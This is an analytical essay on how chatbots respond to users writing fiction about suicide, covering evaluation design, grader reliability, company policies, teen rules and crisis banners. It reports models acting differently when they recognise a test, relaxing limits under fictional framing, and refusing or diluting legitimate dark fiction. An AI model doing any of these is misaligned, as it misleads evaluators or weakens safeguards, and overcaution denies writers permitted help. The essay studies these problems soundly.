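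*Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions, includes a more specific check of its simulated users. Two of its researchers, both with doctoral training in clinical psychology, rated individual messages for distress and delusional content without seeing the rest of the conversation. The team then compared these ratings with what the simulation was supposed to express. The method works for users who speak for themselves but would fail for role-play, because a line in Daniel's voice may express severe distress whether or not the person typing it is a contented novelist. Raters would need the whole conversation, and even then they might disagree.

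Human writers can replace the software. For *DistressBench* (2026), licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the prompts and marking criteria, and trained red-teamers produced a separate set of long conversations. Clinicians know how people in crisis talk to them, but they may know less about how the same people talk to a chatbot late at night, or how somebody asks for help with a manuscript. The paper states that the test doesn't measure real-world harm, that a high score doesn't show that a chatbot is fit to serve as a mental health product, and that the marking assumes the user is in the United States.

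*DistressBench* keeps half of its conversations private because developers could otherwise train models on the test and distort its rankings. Transluce has instead released its transcripts, profiles and marking criteria so that others can check its work. This makes its current results more trustworthy, but future results from the same test may be less reliable if developers train models on the released material.

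A model may also recognise that it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped something it did. Those audits covered behaviour in general, not suicide. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, so it is unclear whether real users would get better or worse replies.

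### Automated graders

Most large evaluations use a language model as the grader because paying people to read 50,000 conversations would be too expensive. The concern is that one model might fail to catch another's mistakes. VERA-MH's ratings stayed stable when its developers changed the grading model. That test is necessary, but models that learned from similar text can make similar mistakes, so they could agree and still be wrong.

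Comparing judges' ratings with those of clinicians is the better check. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) presents SIM-VAIL, a system in which language models play users with different mental health vulnerabilities and try to draw out harmful replies. In a validation study, clinicians annotated the material following written instructions. Transluce also used human labelling, among other methods, to check its judges.

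Agreement with clinicians can be misleading when failures are rare. Imagine 100 replies, of which clinicians fail five. A useless grader that passes everything would agree with them 95% of the time. Researchers can correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes a reply. For the useless grader, both are 0.95 and kappa is 0. This matters more as chatbots improve, because a grader that passes every reply will then have higher observed agreement. A grader can also hardly be more reliable than the people who set its standard, and the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI sometimes disagreed.

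Warmth is also hard to grade. SIM-VAIL argues that validation and warmth, which safety guidelines usually encourage, can cause harm when they fit the way a person's illness works. A chatbot that praises a distressed user's story as honest and beautiful may be giving good feedback on the prose while confirming the user's belief that their family would be better off without them. A grader with a checklist might count the praise as empathy. To catch the problem, it would have to consider what the praise was for, and human readers are also most likely to disagree about that.

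### The missing writers

The biggest weakness in the evidence on fiction is the choice of users. Transluce's simulated users are in crisis, so a chatbot that refuses to write them a story about suicide looks safe even if it would refuse everyone. To show whether a chatbot refuses only users at risk, a test must also include people who want such a story and are not in danger.

Suppose researchers test three invented chatbots on requests for a full farewell note, using one group of distressed users and one group of writers who are not at risk. They can subtract the share of writers from whom a chatbot withholds the note from the share of distressed users from whom it does so:

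*J* = share withheld from distressed users − share withheld from writers

A score of 1 means that the chatbot separates the groups perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't separate them at all.

| Chatbot | Withheld from distressed users | Withheld from writers | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every note | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Writes every note | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Uses the rest of the conversation | 70% | 5% | 0.65 |

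If the researchers had tested only distressed users, the chatbot that refuses every request for a note would have scored highest. A company that trained its models against such a test would push them towards refusal, and its scores would rise while novelists got less help. Anthropic's multi-turn evaluation partly guards against this by lowering Claude's score for over-refusal, but the company hasn't published its over-refusal results for fiction.

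*Lost in Delusion* offers a model for a better test, because it pairs each conversation that contains a delusion with a matched one that doesn't. Researchers could do the same with Daniel. Two users would work on the same chapter for the same number of messages and then ask for the same note. Halfway through, one would mention that they have been thinking about dying, and the other that they have been thinking about the ending. Any consistent difference between the replies would come from that remark.

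Researchers could start with simulated writers, but the software that plays them would probably make them too easy to recognise. Real novelists abandon drafts, ask odd questions and complain about their own lives. Some of them are at risk, so researchers couldn't put everyone with a manuscript in the safe group. They could instead ask participants about suicidal thoughts in a confidential questionnaire. The survey of non-disclosure suggests that some people will answer one more openly than they would answer a doctor. The study would also need trained staff ready to help anyone whose answers caused concern.

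A chatbot should withhold method information from both groups, so this material has to be scored differently. The best possible result is 100% in each column, which gives a *J* of 0. *J* is useful for material such as the farewell note, where a good answer depends on who is asking.

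## Helping people who write about suicide

A test that included writers would show how many of them a chatbot turns away, but it would weigh every refusal equally. A refusal probably harms novelists least. They would be briefly annoyed, but they could write the chapter themselves or try a different chatbot.

Refusing to help a screenwriter with a script about suicide can also affect the audience. A chatbot that helps can suggest leaving out the method, or giving a character whose brother has died someone to call. If it refuses, the screenwriter carries on without those suggestions.

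Bereaved people have less choice of subject. A woman whose brother died by suicide might want help with a eulogy, or with a story in which he is funny again. Gilbert's handbook for creative-writing teachers opens in a community centre, where someone in a class of older adults has written about the day their sibling died and the room goes still. A teacher who changed the subject then would be unkind, and a chatbot's refusal could feel much the same. A refusal could be worse for someone writing a memoir after surviving a suicide attempt, because the chatbot would be declining to discuss part of their own life.

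Such writers may be fairly common. The Poetry Foundation's *Responding to Violent Poems in the Classroom* (2007) describes a creative-writing teacher's anonymous survey of 50 students at a college in Virginia, 35 of whom had been victims of violence or had a close friend who had experienced abuse, murder, suicide, assault or rape. The teacher called the survey unscientific, and its count doesn't separate suicide from the rest. *Creative Crisis*, a study of secondary English classes in one southern US state, found a disturbing number of texts about self-inflicted violence. It concludes that teachers should expect violent writing, particularly from students who have been victims of violence. A chatbot that refuses dark material would therefore tend to refuse the people with the most experience of it.

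It is hard to say how often chatbots do this, because neither Anthropic's published refusal rates nor OpenAI's tests of safe-completion training cover dark fiction. A useful measurement would also have to count less obvious failures, such as a chapter in which the model replaces Daniel's death with a hopeful conversation the writer didn't ask for.

### Does the writing help?

Some people write about suicide to cope with their own suicidal thoughts, and the harm of refusing to help them depends partly on whether the writing benefits them. The closest research is on expressive writing, in which people write freely about a difficult experience without worrying about grammar or spelling. In the usual experiment, as *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience* describes it, participants write for 15 to 20 minutes on three or four consecutive days, while a control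 group writes about something neutral. In one of the first studies, undergraduates who wrote about a difficult event had significantly fewer medical visits at a six-month follow-up.

Researchers disagree about how well that early promise has held up. *Expressive writing to reduce depressive and anxiety symptoms among sexual minority veterans*, a 2026 trial protocol, says forty years of research have consistently shown that the method can improve mental and physical health. Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, acknowledge impressive results but call them difficult to replicate. *Unexpected effects of expressive writing on post-disaster distress* reports a trial of 1,090 women who were pregnant or had recently given birth when Hurricane Harvey flooded the Houston area. It started from the view that thirty years of research had not settled whether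 expressive writing works better than a placebo. The cautious reading seems safer, partly because people who write trial protocols have to justify running the trial.

The evidence is even thinner for people with suicidal thoughts. *Written Exposure Therapy for Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms and Suicide Risk* (2025) reports a trial with 95 suicidal patients in a military psychiatric unit who also had symptoms of post-traumatic stress. All received the usual treatment, and about half also received written exposure therapy, a brief treatment based on expressive writing, along with help making a crisis plan. Clinicians' assessments showed no significant differences between the groups.

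The writing may still have helped. With 47 patients in one group and 48 in the other, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations and could easily miss a smaller one. The stories of recovery discussed earlier reduced suicidal ideation by only 0.22 standard deviations. Hospital patients also receive a lot of other help, which leaves less room for an extra treatment to show a benefit.

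Two trials may add evidence. TrialX lists one that adapts written exposure to the distress of a suicidal crisis, for military personnel who have been hospitalised because of one. Its investigators mention encouraging pilot data but knew of no earlier study that had made this adaptation. Syfrah lists a randomised trial of an expressive-writing programme for suicidal ideation and self-injury, in which participants and researchers will know who is in which group, so their expectations could influence the results.

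There is also a short-term risk. *Employing open/hidden administration in psychotherapy research* notes that expressive writing makes people feel worse before it improves their well-being. For most people this means a bad evening, but it could be dangerous for someone with suicidal thoughts. A chatbot user may also be alone, whereas a patient in a hospital trial has staff nearby.

The participants in these studies wrote about things that had happened to them, and they did the writing themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot for a chapter about Daniel may have written only one sentence. If the benefit comes from putting an experience into one's own words, a chapter written by the chatbot can't provide it. The research therefore gives little support to the idea that refusing to write a story deprives someone of a treatment. It does give chatbots a modest reason to help people who are writing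 to cope, for example by asking what happens next or tidying up a paragraph, while leaving most of the sentences to them.

### OpenAI's rules for adults

Companies have had to set rules without waiting for better evidence. In September 2025, Altman said adults should get help with a story that depicts a suicide. That position can be checked against OpenAI's current formal rules in the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

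The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks rules by who can override them. The rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm ranks highest, so neither a user nor a firm that builds a writing app on the model can switch it off. It has no exception for fiction, although the rule against extreme gore has one for artistic work. But a sad chapter without usable method information doesn't enable self-harm, so an adult's request is enough for the model to write it. On that reading, Altman's position is consistent with the Model Spec.

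The rule also covers people who never state an intention, if the context strongly suggests a credible risk. One example is a person who suggests that everyone might be better off if they went away for good. Daniel believes something very similar, so the model has to determine whether such a sentence expresses his view or the user's. The Model Spec contains no worked example of this in fiction.

Another rule may matter more for writers who bring their own pages. OpenAI wants its models to translate, summarise or correct sensitive text that a user supplies, even if they wouldn't normally produce it, because the user already has it. The models may not fill in missing parts or improve dangerous details, and the rule on self-harm still applies. But the exception suits the woman with the eulogy and the survivor with the memoir rather well, because they already have the story and mainly need help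 with the sentences.

The Model Spec also treats some evasive replies as failures. If someone discloses suicidal thoughts, the model should never change the subject or end the conversation, and the examples of violations include a reply that cites discomfort and suggests another topic. These rules don't guarantee how ChatGPT will behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior.

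### Everyone who might send the message

Anthropic takes a different approach to such requests in its constitution, which sets out the character and conduct it wants from Claude. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and to find the best response across all of them. This reasoning suits a chatbot because many people send nearly the same words, so Claude's way of answering them works more like a policy than a single decision.

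Take the request for Daniel's chapter. Suppose that a share *q* of the people who send it are in danger, that the chapter benefits each of the others by an amount *b*, and that it harms each person in danger by an average amount *c*. Writing the chapter is better than refusing it if

(1 − *q*) × *b* > *q* × *c*

which is the same as

*c* / *b* < (1 − *q*) / *q*

If 5% of the senders are in danger, the chapter is worth writing unless it harms each of them more than 19 times as much as it helps each of the others. If 0.15% are in danger, the limit is about 666 times.

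If the chapter includes method information, *c* could include somebody's life, while *b* barely rises, because the scene works without that information. If the chapter leaves it out, *c* is much smaller. It might even be negative if writing about themselves tends to make people feel better, though the research on expressive writing is too uncertain to count on that.

If a chatbot writes a chapter about suicide but leaves out the method, it gives a novelist nearly everything she wanted without giving usable information to someone who is using fiction as a pretext. A person who is writing about themselves also gets a reply and a reason to keep talking, which a refusal might not give them.

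Whether to write the farewell note depends on what the user has already disclosed, because different people would plausibly send the same request at different points in a conversation. Among strangers who show no distress, *q* may be low enough to justify at least a partial note. After a user has disclosed a plan to die, a reasonable *q* might be 50%. The limit is then 1, so the note is worth writing only if it would harm a person in danger less than it would help a writer.

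Under this formula, satisfying enough novelists can outweigh a death, and if *q* is small enough, almost any harm is acceptable. Many people would reject that trade at any ratio, and they'd have a good case, so the limit on method information shouldn't depend on anyone's estimate of *q*. Once the chapter leaves out that information, the formula mostly compares a writer's disappointment with a much smaller and less certain harm.

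In practice, any explanation that reliably gets Claude to help will attract people who need a pretext. Claude would have to judge a policy by its effect on those future senders as well as on the people who send the message now. Writing a chapter without method information is still a good policy by this standard, because the chapter offers very little to someone using it as a pretext.

### Different rules for teenagers

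One way to divide the senders is by age. In the same September 2025 post, Altman wrote that OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers "even in a creative writing setting". Under that policy, ChatGPT would refuse to write any of Daniel's chapter for a 16-year-old, even if it could write it carefully.

OpenAI has since used softer language. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) asks for "extra care" in discussions of self-harm and suicide, which implies that some discussion is allowed. It also promises to treat teenagers "like teens, neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced a separate version of the chatbot in August, describes safeguards that reduce exposure to harmful content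 while still letting teenagers learn, create and explore. ConnectSafely's *AI for Youth Shouldn't Just Be Powerful, It Must Be Safe* lists depictions of self-harm among the content that OpenAI wants teenagers to see less of.

OpenAI has stressed that its limits for teenagers apply even to prompts that users present as "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational", according to CDO Magazine. They rule out first-person violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. So a teenager might get some help with a story about Daniel but be unable to have the chatbot speak as him. These announcements neither repeat nor withdraw Altman's ban on the subject of suicide in creative writing, so a teenager reading them couldn't be sure which rule applied.

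Other companies draw the line in different places:

- Meta said in September 2025 that it was blocking its chatbots from talking with teenagers about suicide and self-harm and directing them to expert resources, DRG News (2025) reported.
- Character.AI restricts the format as well as the subject. ConductAtlas refers to a separate model for under-18s and controls on access, and in October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors.
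- Anthropic offers Claude as an assistant for adults. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, advises teenagers not to use it for emotional support.

Instagram set an earlier precedent in October 2019, when it banned fictional and illustrated depictions of suicide and self-harm, along with content containing methods, according to Stamos's lecture slides *Suicide and Self-Harm*. But Instagram posts, unlike a chapter written by a chatbot, go straight to many strangers.

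The case for treating teenagers differently is strong. The disputed rise in suicides after the release of *13 Reasons Why* was found among 10- to 17-year-olds but not in older groups. Mock and colleagues' simulations showed that chatbots also respond poorly to indirect signs that a young person is in trouble, even when they have the user's age. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that chatbots got sidetracked by minor details and didn't recognise when several symptoms together amounted to a crisis. If a model can't identify which teenagers are at risk, a rule that covers all of them has obvious appeal.

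The formula leads to the same conclusion. If a larger share of the teenagers who ask for such a story are in danger, and the story could harm each of them more, the model should hold back more readily. If *q* were 20%, for example, the limit would fall from 19 to 4.

OpenAI estimates users' ages partly from how they use ChatGPT, and if it is unsure, it gives them the teenage version. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* warns that the prediction can be wrong. According to CADE's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for teenage users*, an adult in the wrong version can verify their age through Persona, an outside service. That is a lot to ask of someone who only wants help with a chapter. Writers may be unusually easy to misjudge, because their use of ChatGPT can resemble a teenager's, as when a novelist spends three weeks drafting a 15-year-old's diary.

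Mistaking a teenager for an adult is more worrying. Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders don't know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. Some teenagers will get the adult version of the chapter, so a company has to be able to defend giving it to a 15-year-old. That reduces the extra safety that separating users by age can provide.

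A ban also affects teenagers with good reasons to write about suicide. One may have lost a friend last term, and another may have survived an attempt at 13 and want to write a poem about it for English class. They could well be at higher risk than their classmates, which is an argument for caution, but a flat refusal doesn't make them safer unless they then talk to somebody else. Some would, but others might take the refusal as proof that nobody wants to hear about it. No study seems to have compared the two outcomes.

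On balance, helping with extra care is easier to defend than refusing to help. For the poem about the friend's death, ChatGPT could help the student write about the friendship, the funeral and the empty chair in maths without describing the death itself, and ask who else might like to read the poem. It could decline to write a farewell note for any teenager. ChatGPT for Teens already has a study mode that guides students through an algebra problem instead of solving it for them. A similar approach to the poem would let the student do the writing, which is the part that might help.

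### How writing teachers respond

Teachers of creative writing dealt with this problem long before chatbots. After a student carried out a mass shooting at Virginia Tech in April 2007, his violent writing drew attention. That August, the university's seven creative-writing professors approved guidelines that *Crisis of Conscience* (Hummel, 2007) describes as possibly the first of their kind in the United States. Inside Higher Ed reported that the professors wrote them with graduate teaching assistants in mind, since a new assistant may have little experience.

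Virginia Tech's *Responding to Disturbing Creative Writing* (2007) begins by protecting students' freedom to write without feeling that the programme is monitoring their themes. It also says that instructors shouldn't feel they must act as therapists or police officers, and that gruesome details alone don't establish a problem. The guide covers violence towards others more than suicide, but it includes writing that suggests deep desperation or a risk of self-harm.

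An instructor who is worried, but doesn't feel threatened, starts with an informal talk, ideally before or after class. The instructor asks what inspired the text, what drives its characters and which published authors the student has been reading, and then mostly listens. If the student hints at wanting help, or can't or won't discuss the piece as literature, the instructor encourages a visit to the counselling centre, may offer to make the appointment, and checks later whether the student went. The instructor consults the head of the programme only if the worry persists, and the department brings in the wider university after that. The University of Oregon's *Disturbing Creative Writing* adapts the same advice and adds that the instructor can offer to go to counselling with the student.

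The least convincing part of the Virginia Tech guide is its test of whether a text shows a literary sensibility that judges the characters' thoughts, or only unmediated rage. Dewey Cornell, a forensic psychologist, told Edutopia that he wouldn't ask teachers to make a judgement "that even trained psychologists find difficult to make". The guide itself says that nobody can predict behaviour from writing alone, so its literary questions are more useful for starting a conversation than for judging what a writer will do.

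Asking directly can go badly too. Minnesota Daily's *When does creative writing become concerning* describes how Schumacher, who then directed the University of Minnesota's creative-writing programme, asked a student who wrote violent poems whether he intended to harm himself or others. He replied that if he did, he wouldn't tell her. His answer was unnerving but logical, and it fits the evidence that denials are only weakly reassuring. A direct question is still worth asking when there is a clear sign of danger. Without one, talking about the poems lets a student say much more than a yes-or-no question does.

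A chatbot can borrow much of this. It can ask what Daniel was like before he became unhappy, or what his sister misses most. A novelist's answers will improve the chapter, and somebody writing about themselves may start to say so. But the chatbot shouldn't make its help with the scene depend on the answer, because people who notice this will give whatever answer gets them the scene. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its rules on illicit behaviour, forbids asking users about their intent to decide whether to refuse, and the same restraint makes sense here.

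The test for literary sensibility doesn't transfer at all, because the chatbot may have written the text itself.

A teacher who reads a student's poem about suicide can look at the student's earlier work, talk to colleagues who have taught the student, notice whether the student looks tired, and follow up at the next class. A chatbot often has only one conversation, and the user can close it as soon as a question feels intrusive. The poem is also already finished, so the teacher can respond without writing any of it. A chatbot has to decide whether to write more while it is still learning about the user.

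## Detecting and responding to risk across a conversation

A chatbot can look for signs of risk in what a student has typed, but it can't see whether the student looks tired. How much it looks at depends on the company. Saltz and Leibowicz list the units a company could analyse: a single message, a conversation, several conversations, a whole account, and signals from outside the service.

### From one message to a whole account

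A request for the chapter in which Daniel dies contains little beyond a theme and a genre. A system that analyses one message at a time can catch an open statement of suicidal intent, but it can't tell the three possible senders apart from this request alone.

Across a conversation, the system can compare a user's current request with earlier ones and consider remarks the user made between drafts. Most of the important cues about risk in fictional requests appear only when messages are considered together, but models often fail to combine cues scattered over many messages.

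Someone might also mention suicidal thoughts on Monday, then ask for Daniel's chapter in a new chat on Thursday. Unless the company carries over information from the earlier chat, the chatbot will have no record of Monday's message when it responds.

An account may hold months of conversations, along with the user's settings and any earlier flags. A company could use it to compare the user's writing with their own earlier writing, as the study of Virginia Woolf's letters and diaries did for one person. But mistakes also last longer at the account level, and a bad week in March could affect how a chatbot treats the user's comic novel in June. Fiction could also lead a company to misjudge a user's age. Claude.ai is for adults only, so Anthropic uses classifiers to flag users who say they are under 18, and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. A novelist writing as a fifteen-year-old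 narrator could be flagged by mistake, and could lose the account if the confirmation isn't careful.

Some evidence of risk comes from outside the conversation. Anthropic has separate procedures for concerns from user reports or third parties, and it assesses how specific and imminent the risk seems. For example, a friend who has read the story and knows about the writer's divorce could give the company information that a classifier could not get from the text.

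### Cues in and around a story

A user's earlier disclosure of suicidal thoughts or self-harm is the most useful sign of risk, because the chatbot can understand it without interpreting the story. If a user wrote last night that they didn't want to be alive, the chatbot should keep that in mind when it reads the chapter of fiction they send tonight.

A character may also come to resemble the user. Daniel starts out as a schoolteacher with a sister, and twenty messages later he has the user's commute and quarrel with the head of department. Novelists often borrow from their own lives, so these details mean little. It is more worrying if Daniel takes on the user's reasons for despair. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a theory that the desire for suicide can arise when people feel both that they are a burden and that they don't belong. Daniel has to express both feelings for the chapter to make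 sense, but they become a sign of risk when the user has also expressed them outside the story.

Another cue is a shift from plot questions, such as when Daniel's sister first suspects something, to practical questions about what would happen in real life. Writers who care about accuracy also ask practical questions, but they usually return to the scene. If the user no longer mentions the sister, the school or the chapter number, they may no longer be working on a story.

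Farewells to real people are harder to attribute to the story. The user might ask for Daniel's note to use their own sister's name or mention a holiday that only the two of them would remember. A novelist could have a reason for this, but the chatbot can easily ask what it is.

Some signs that clinicians use elsewhere are little help in fiction, such as the increased use of personal pronouns that Saltz and Leibowicz mention. A first-person novel is full of "I", while someone describing their own feelings through a male character will write "he". Even a slip from "he" to "I" when discussing the plot proves little, since writers say things like "I die on page 200" about their characters.

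These cues are reasonable guesses, but nobody seems to have measured how much more common any of them is among people at risk than among other people who write about suicide.

### Input, label, threshold, action

A system that acts on such cues has to make a decision based on text. Suppose the user pastes in a page from chapter nine, in which Daniel thinks his family would be better off without him, and asks for comments.

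The first step is to choose how much of the conversation to give the classifier, which could be only the latest message or the last fifty. If a user explains that they are sharing chapter nine of a novel and pastes the page in the next message, a classifier given only the latest message cannot use the explanation.

The classifier then gives the text a score for each label, and these scores depend heavily on how the developers define the labels. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025), a preprint on chatbots and mental health crises, defines suicidal ideation as the user expressing passive or active thoughts about wanting to die. One of its examples is very close to what Daniel thinks. Under this definition, Daniel's thought counts only if the user shares it, and the page doesn't show whether the user does.

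Next, the system compares the score with a threshold. A sensible threshold depends on what the system will do once the score passes it. The earlier comparison of benefit and harm across everyone who might send a message also works for a single user. If *p* is the chance that the user is at risk, *B* the net benefit of acting if they are, and *C* the cost of acting if they aren't, acting is worthwhile when

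*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

With invented values of 100 for a banner's benefit and 1 for its harm, the threshold is about 1%. If telephoning a relative had a benefit of 300 and a harm of 100, the threshold would be 25%. In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.15%, 1.2% of flags were correct, which is just enough to justify the banner but far too low to justify the call. A call may also have no net benefit, for instance if the user is afraid of that relative, and then no probability of risk would justify it.

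One classifier can trigger several actions, each at its own threshold. Developers must first check what the scores mean, because a score of 0.3 may not indicate a 30% chance of risk.

The last step is to act on the detected risk, since the earlier steps don't help the user otherwise. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged his messages and that no effective action followed.

Long conversations make novelists more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of a novelist's messages and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one message in a 100-message conversation. In practice, the errors will cluster because a bleak book has dark material on most pages, so some novelists would be flagged often and others rarely. A company that acts on every flag will therefore repeatedly annoy the same people.

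### Anthropic's crisis banner

Anthropic avoids much of this difficulty by showing the same banner whether its classifier detects possible suicidal ideation or fiction that centres on suicide. The system therefore doesn't have to determine whether a character's thoughts are also the user's.

The system shows a banner when a conversation is about suicide, which is usually plain from the text, regardless of the writer's state of mind. Showing one beside a novelist's chapter is therefore not an error by the system's own standard. People who are writing about themselves or using the chapter as a pretext also see the banner, without having to admit anything.

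The design also keeps the burden on users low. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a user can dismiss the banner, and using or ignoring the resources doesn't affect their account. Once shown, the banner doesn't reappear for about two hours, so a novelist who worked on Daniel's death for eight hours would see it about four times. Anthropic says it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it.

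The banner can lead to a safety plan as well as helplines. The nonprofit Koko provides one free and anonymously. In about five minutes, the user writes down their own warning signs, coping strategies, people they can contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call a helpline is not a safety plan. Anthropic recommends that people make the plan when they feel steadier. This is a reason to show the banner early, even to people who are only writing about suicide, because some of them may need the plan later.

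Other companies use similar resources differently. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes local helplines, also from ThroughLine, that users can message with one click. Google's Gemini was stricter when Saltz and Leibowicz compared company policies in February 2026. If a prompt seemed highly likely to involve self-harm, Gemini gave crisis resources and did not continue the conversation, so a novelist whose prompt was judged this way would get no help with the writing.

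A separate system displays the banner without changing Claude's reply, so the banner can't prevent the mixture of help and harm that Transluce found. If the reply contained method information, the banner would rely on the user to ignore what they had just read.

The banner also leaves the user to take the next step alone. Clinicians prefer a warm handoff, in which one professional puts the patient directly in touch with another. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A banner is closer to an electronic referral. Anthropic's help page doesn't include figures on how many people who see the banner go on to contact anyone. A writer who has dismissed it many times may also not notice it when they need it.

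### How accurately models recognise a crisis

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three models on 206 messages from public mental health datasets. The models had to assign each message to one of six crisis categories, including suicidal ideation and self-harm, or to none. Four experts, some with lived experience of mental illness, labelled the same messages.

The best model, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the experts slightly more (average Cohen's kappa of 0.65) than pairs of experts agreed with each other (0.55). This doesn't mean it labels messages better than they do, since a model whose labels fall somewhere between theirs will be fairly close to all of them. Most of the confusion was about anxiety. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. Confusion between suicidal ideation and the other labels was rare.

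This result is encouraging for people who write in their own voice. But there was no label for fiction, so it is weak evidence of how a model would respond to chapter nine.

How well a model recognised a crisis was also a poor guide to how well it answered. The study then scored replies from five models to about 2,000 messages. GPT-4o mini, which had been best at labelling, had the lowest average score. On messages with suicidal ideation it averaged 3.67 out of 5, often because it gave a stock apology and told the user to see a professional. GPT-4o mini was also the judge, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies. Its scores were within one point of the human raters' 84% of the time, while the two raters were that close to each other 95% of the time.

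The rate of harmful replies to suicidal ideation ranged from 0.35% for GPT-5 nano to 6.4% for Grok 4 Fast. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Transluce's results suggest that newer ones do better. The pattern of failures may persist even if the rates fall. When users asked for information connected with self-harm without saying they were in distress, all five models were more likely to answer neutrally or even give instructions, although models could label such messages as signs of a crisis. A fictional frame can turn a disclosure into this kind of request.

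Many replies also listed American helplines, although the researchers ran the tests elsewhere. The models had received only the message, with no information about the user's location. A banner that uses the person's location can list local helplines without any improvement in the model.

Less is known about metaphor. In the study of small models by Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, figurative language was common among the self-harm posts that the classifiers missed. Grin Lord, chief executive of Mpathic, says that most people show risk through subtle behaviour that is "obvious to human clinicians". Axios points out that Mpathic earns money by advising the leading AI companies on such conversations, so it has some interest in presenting the problem as hard for machines and easy for clinicians. Lord's claim also seems optimistic, because the mental health professionals who tried to pick out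 genuine suicide notes were right only about 60% of the time, even though the task did not involve interpreting fiction.

Whole conversations remain much harder to handle safely than single messages. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 replied safely to 99.3% of single messages that posed a potential risk of suicide or self-harm. It behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of multi-turn conversations on the subject, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. These tests used the developer interface. With Claude.ai's system prompt, the figures rose to 100% for single messages and 94% for conversations.

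Anthropic's reviewers noticed part of the reason in conversations on other harmful subjects. The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It also seemed somewhat more easily persuaded than Claude Mythos 5 by framing that made a harmful request look legitimate. Anthropic had seen a similar weakness to fictional and role-play framing in Claude Opus 5. A chatbot may therefore detect a risk early in a conversation but fail to act on it much later, especially if a convincing story comes in between.

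### OpenAI's measures across conversations

OpenAI has tried several ways to make warning signs affect later replies in a conversation. In October 2025, it announced that it was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which gives the user a more careful reply without ending the chat. A novelist might notice only that a character's voice had changed halfway through a scene, which is irritating but easy to fix.

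Switching models doesn't help if the warning sign was in a different chat. For those cases, OpenAI uses safety summaries, the temporary notes mentioned earlier, which it introduced in May 2026. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT can use one in a later conversation only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. They aren't meant to personalise ordinary chats.

OpenAI reported that these changes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% in conversations involving suicide and self-harm. If that is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 30% to 42% or from 60% to 83%, which would leave very different numbers of people with an unsafe reply. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

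In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. With fiction, the accuracy score matters more. A note that "the user believes their family would be better off without them" would be a serious mistake if only Daniel, the character, believed it. ChatGPT could check the words against the chapter during the original conversation, but a week later it might have only the note. A good note would record that the words came from a character and whether the user had expressed anything similar in their own voice.

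OpenAI can also involve other people. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. Adults can name someone through Trusted Contact, which becomes active only if that person accepts within a week.

If OpenAI's automated systems then find a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. It also encourages the user to get in touch themselves and suggests how to begin. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in with the user. The message doesn't include any of the conversation. OpenAI accepts that a notification may not always reflect what the user is going through.

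The human reviewers are an important protection for novelists because they can recognise a chapter heading that an automated system has missed. But the feature only helps people who have switched it on, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone in crisis may find it hard to set up. Like a safety plan, it is best set up before it seems necessary, so ChatGPT could reasonably suggest it to anyone spending months on a book about suicide.

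### Six responses and what they cost a writer

Because so many flags will be wrong, it makes sense to rank the possible responses by what they cost a writer who isn't at risk:

| Response | Cost to a novelist who isn't at risk |
|---|---|
| Banner | A click to dismiss it |
| Gentle question | A sentence to answer or ignore |
| Help without the risky element | A page to write alone |
| Pause in the fiction | An interrupted scene and some awkwardness |
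| Human review | A stranger reads the draft |
| Contacting others | A frightened relative |

The banner and the gentle question need very little evidence. The question would be worth asking even if the classifier had flagged nothing.

A chatbot doesn't need to detect signs of risk before leaving out method information. For farewell notes and similar material, it should hold back more as signs of risk accumulate over the conversation.

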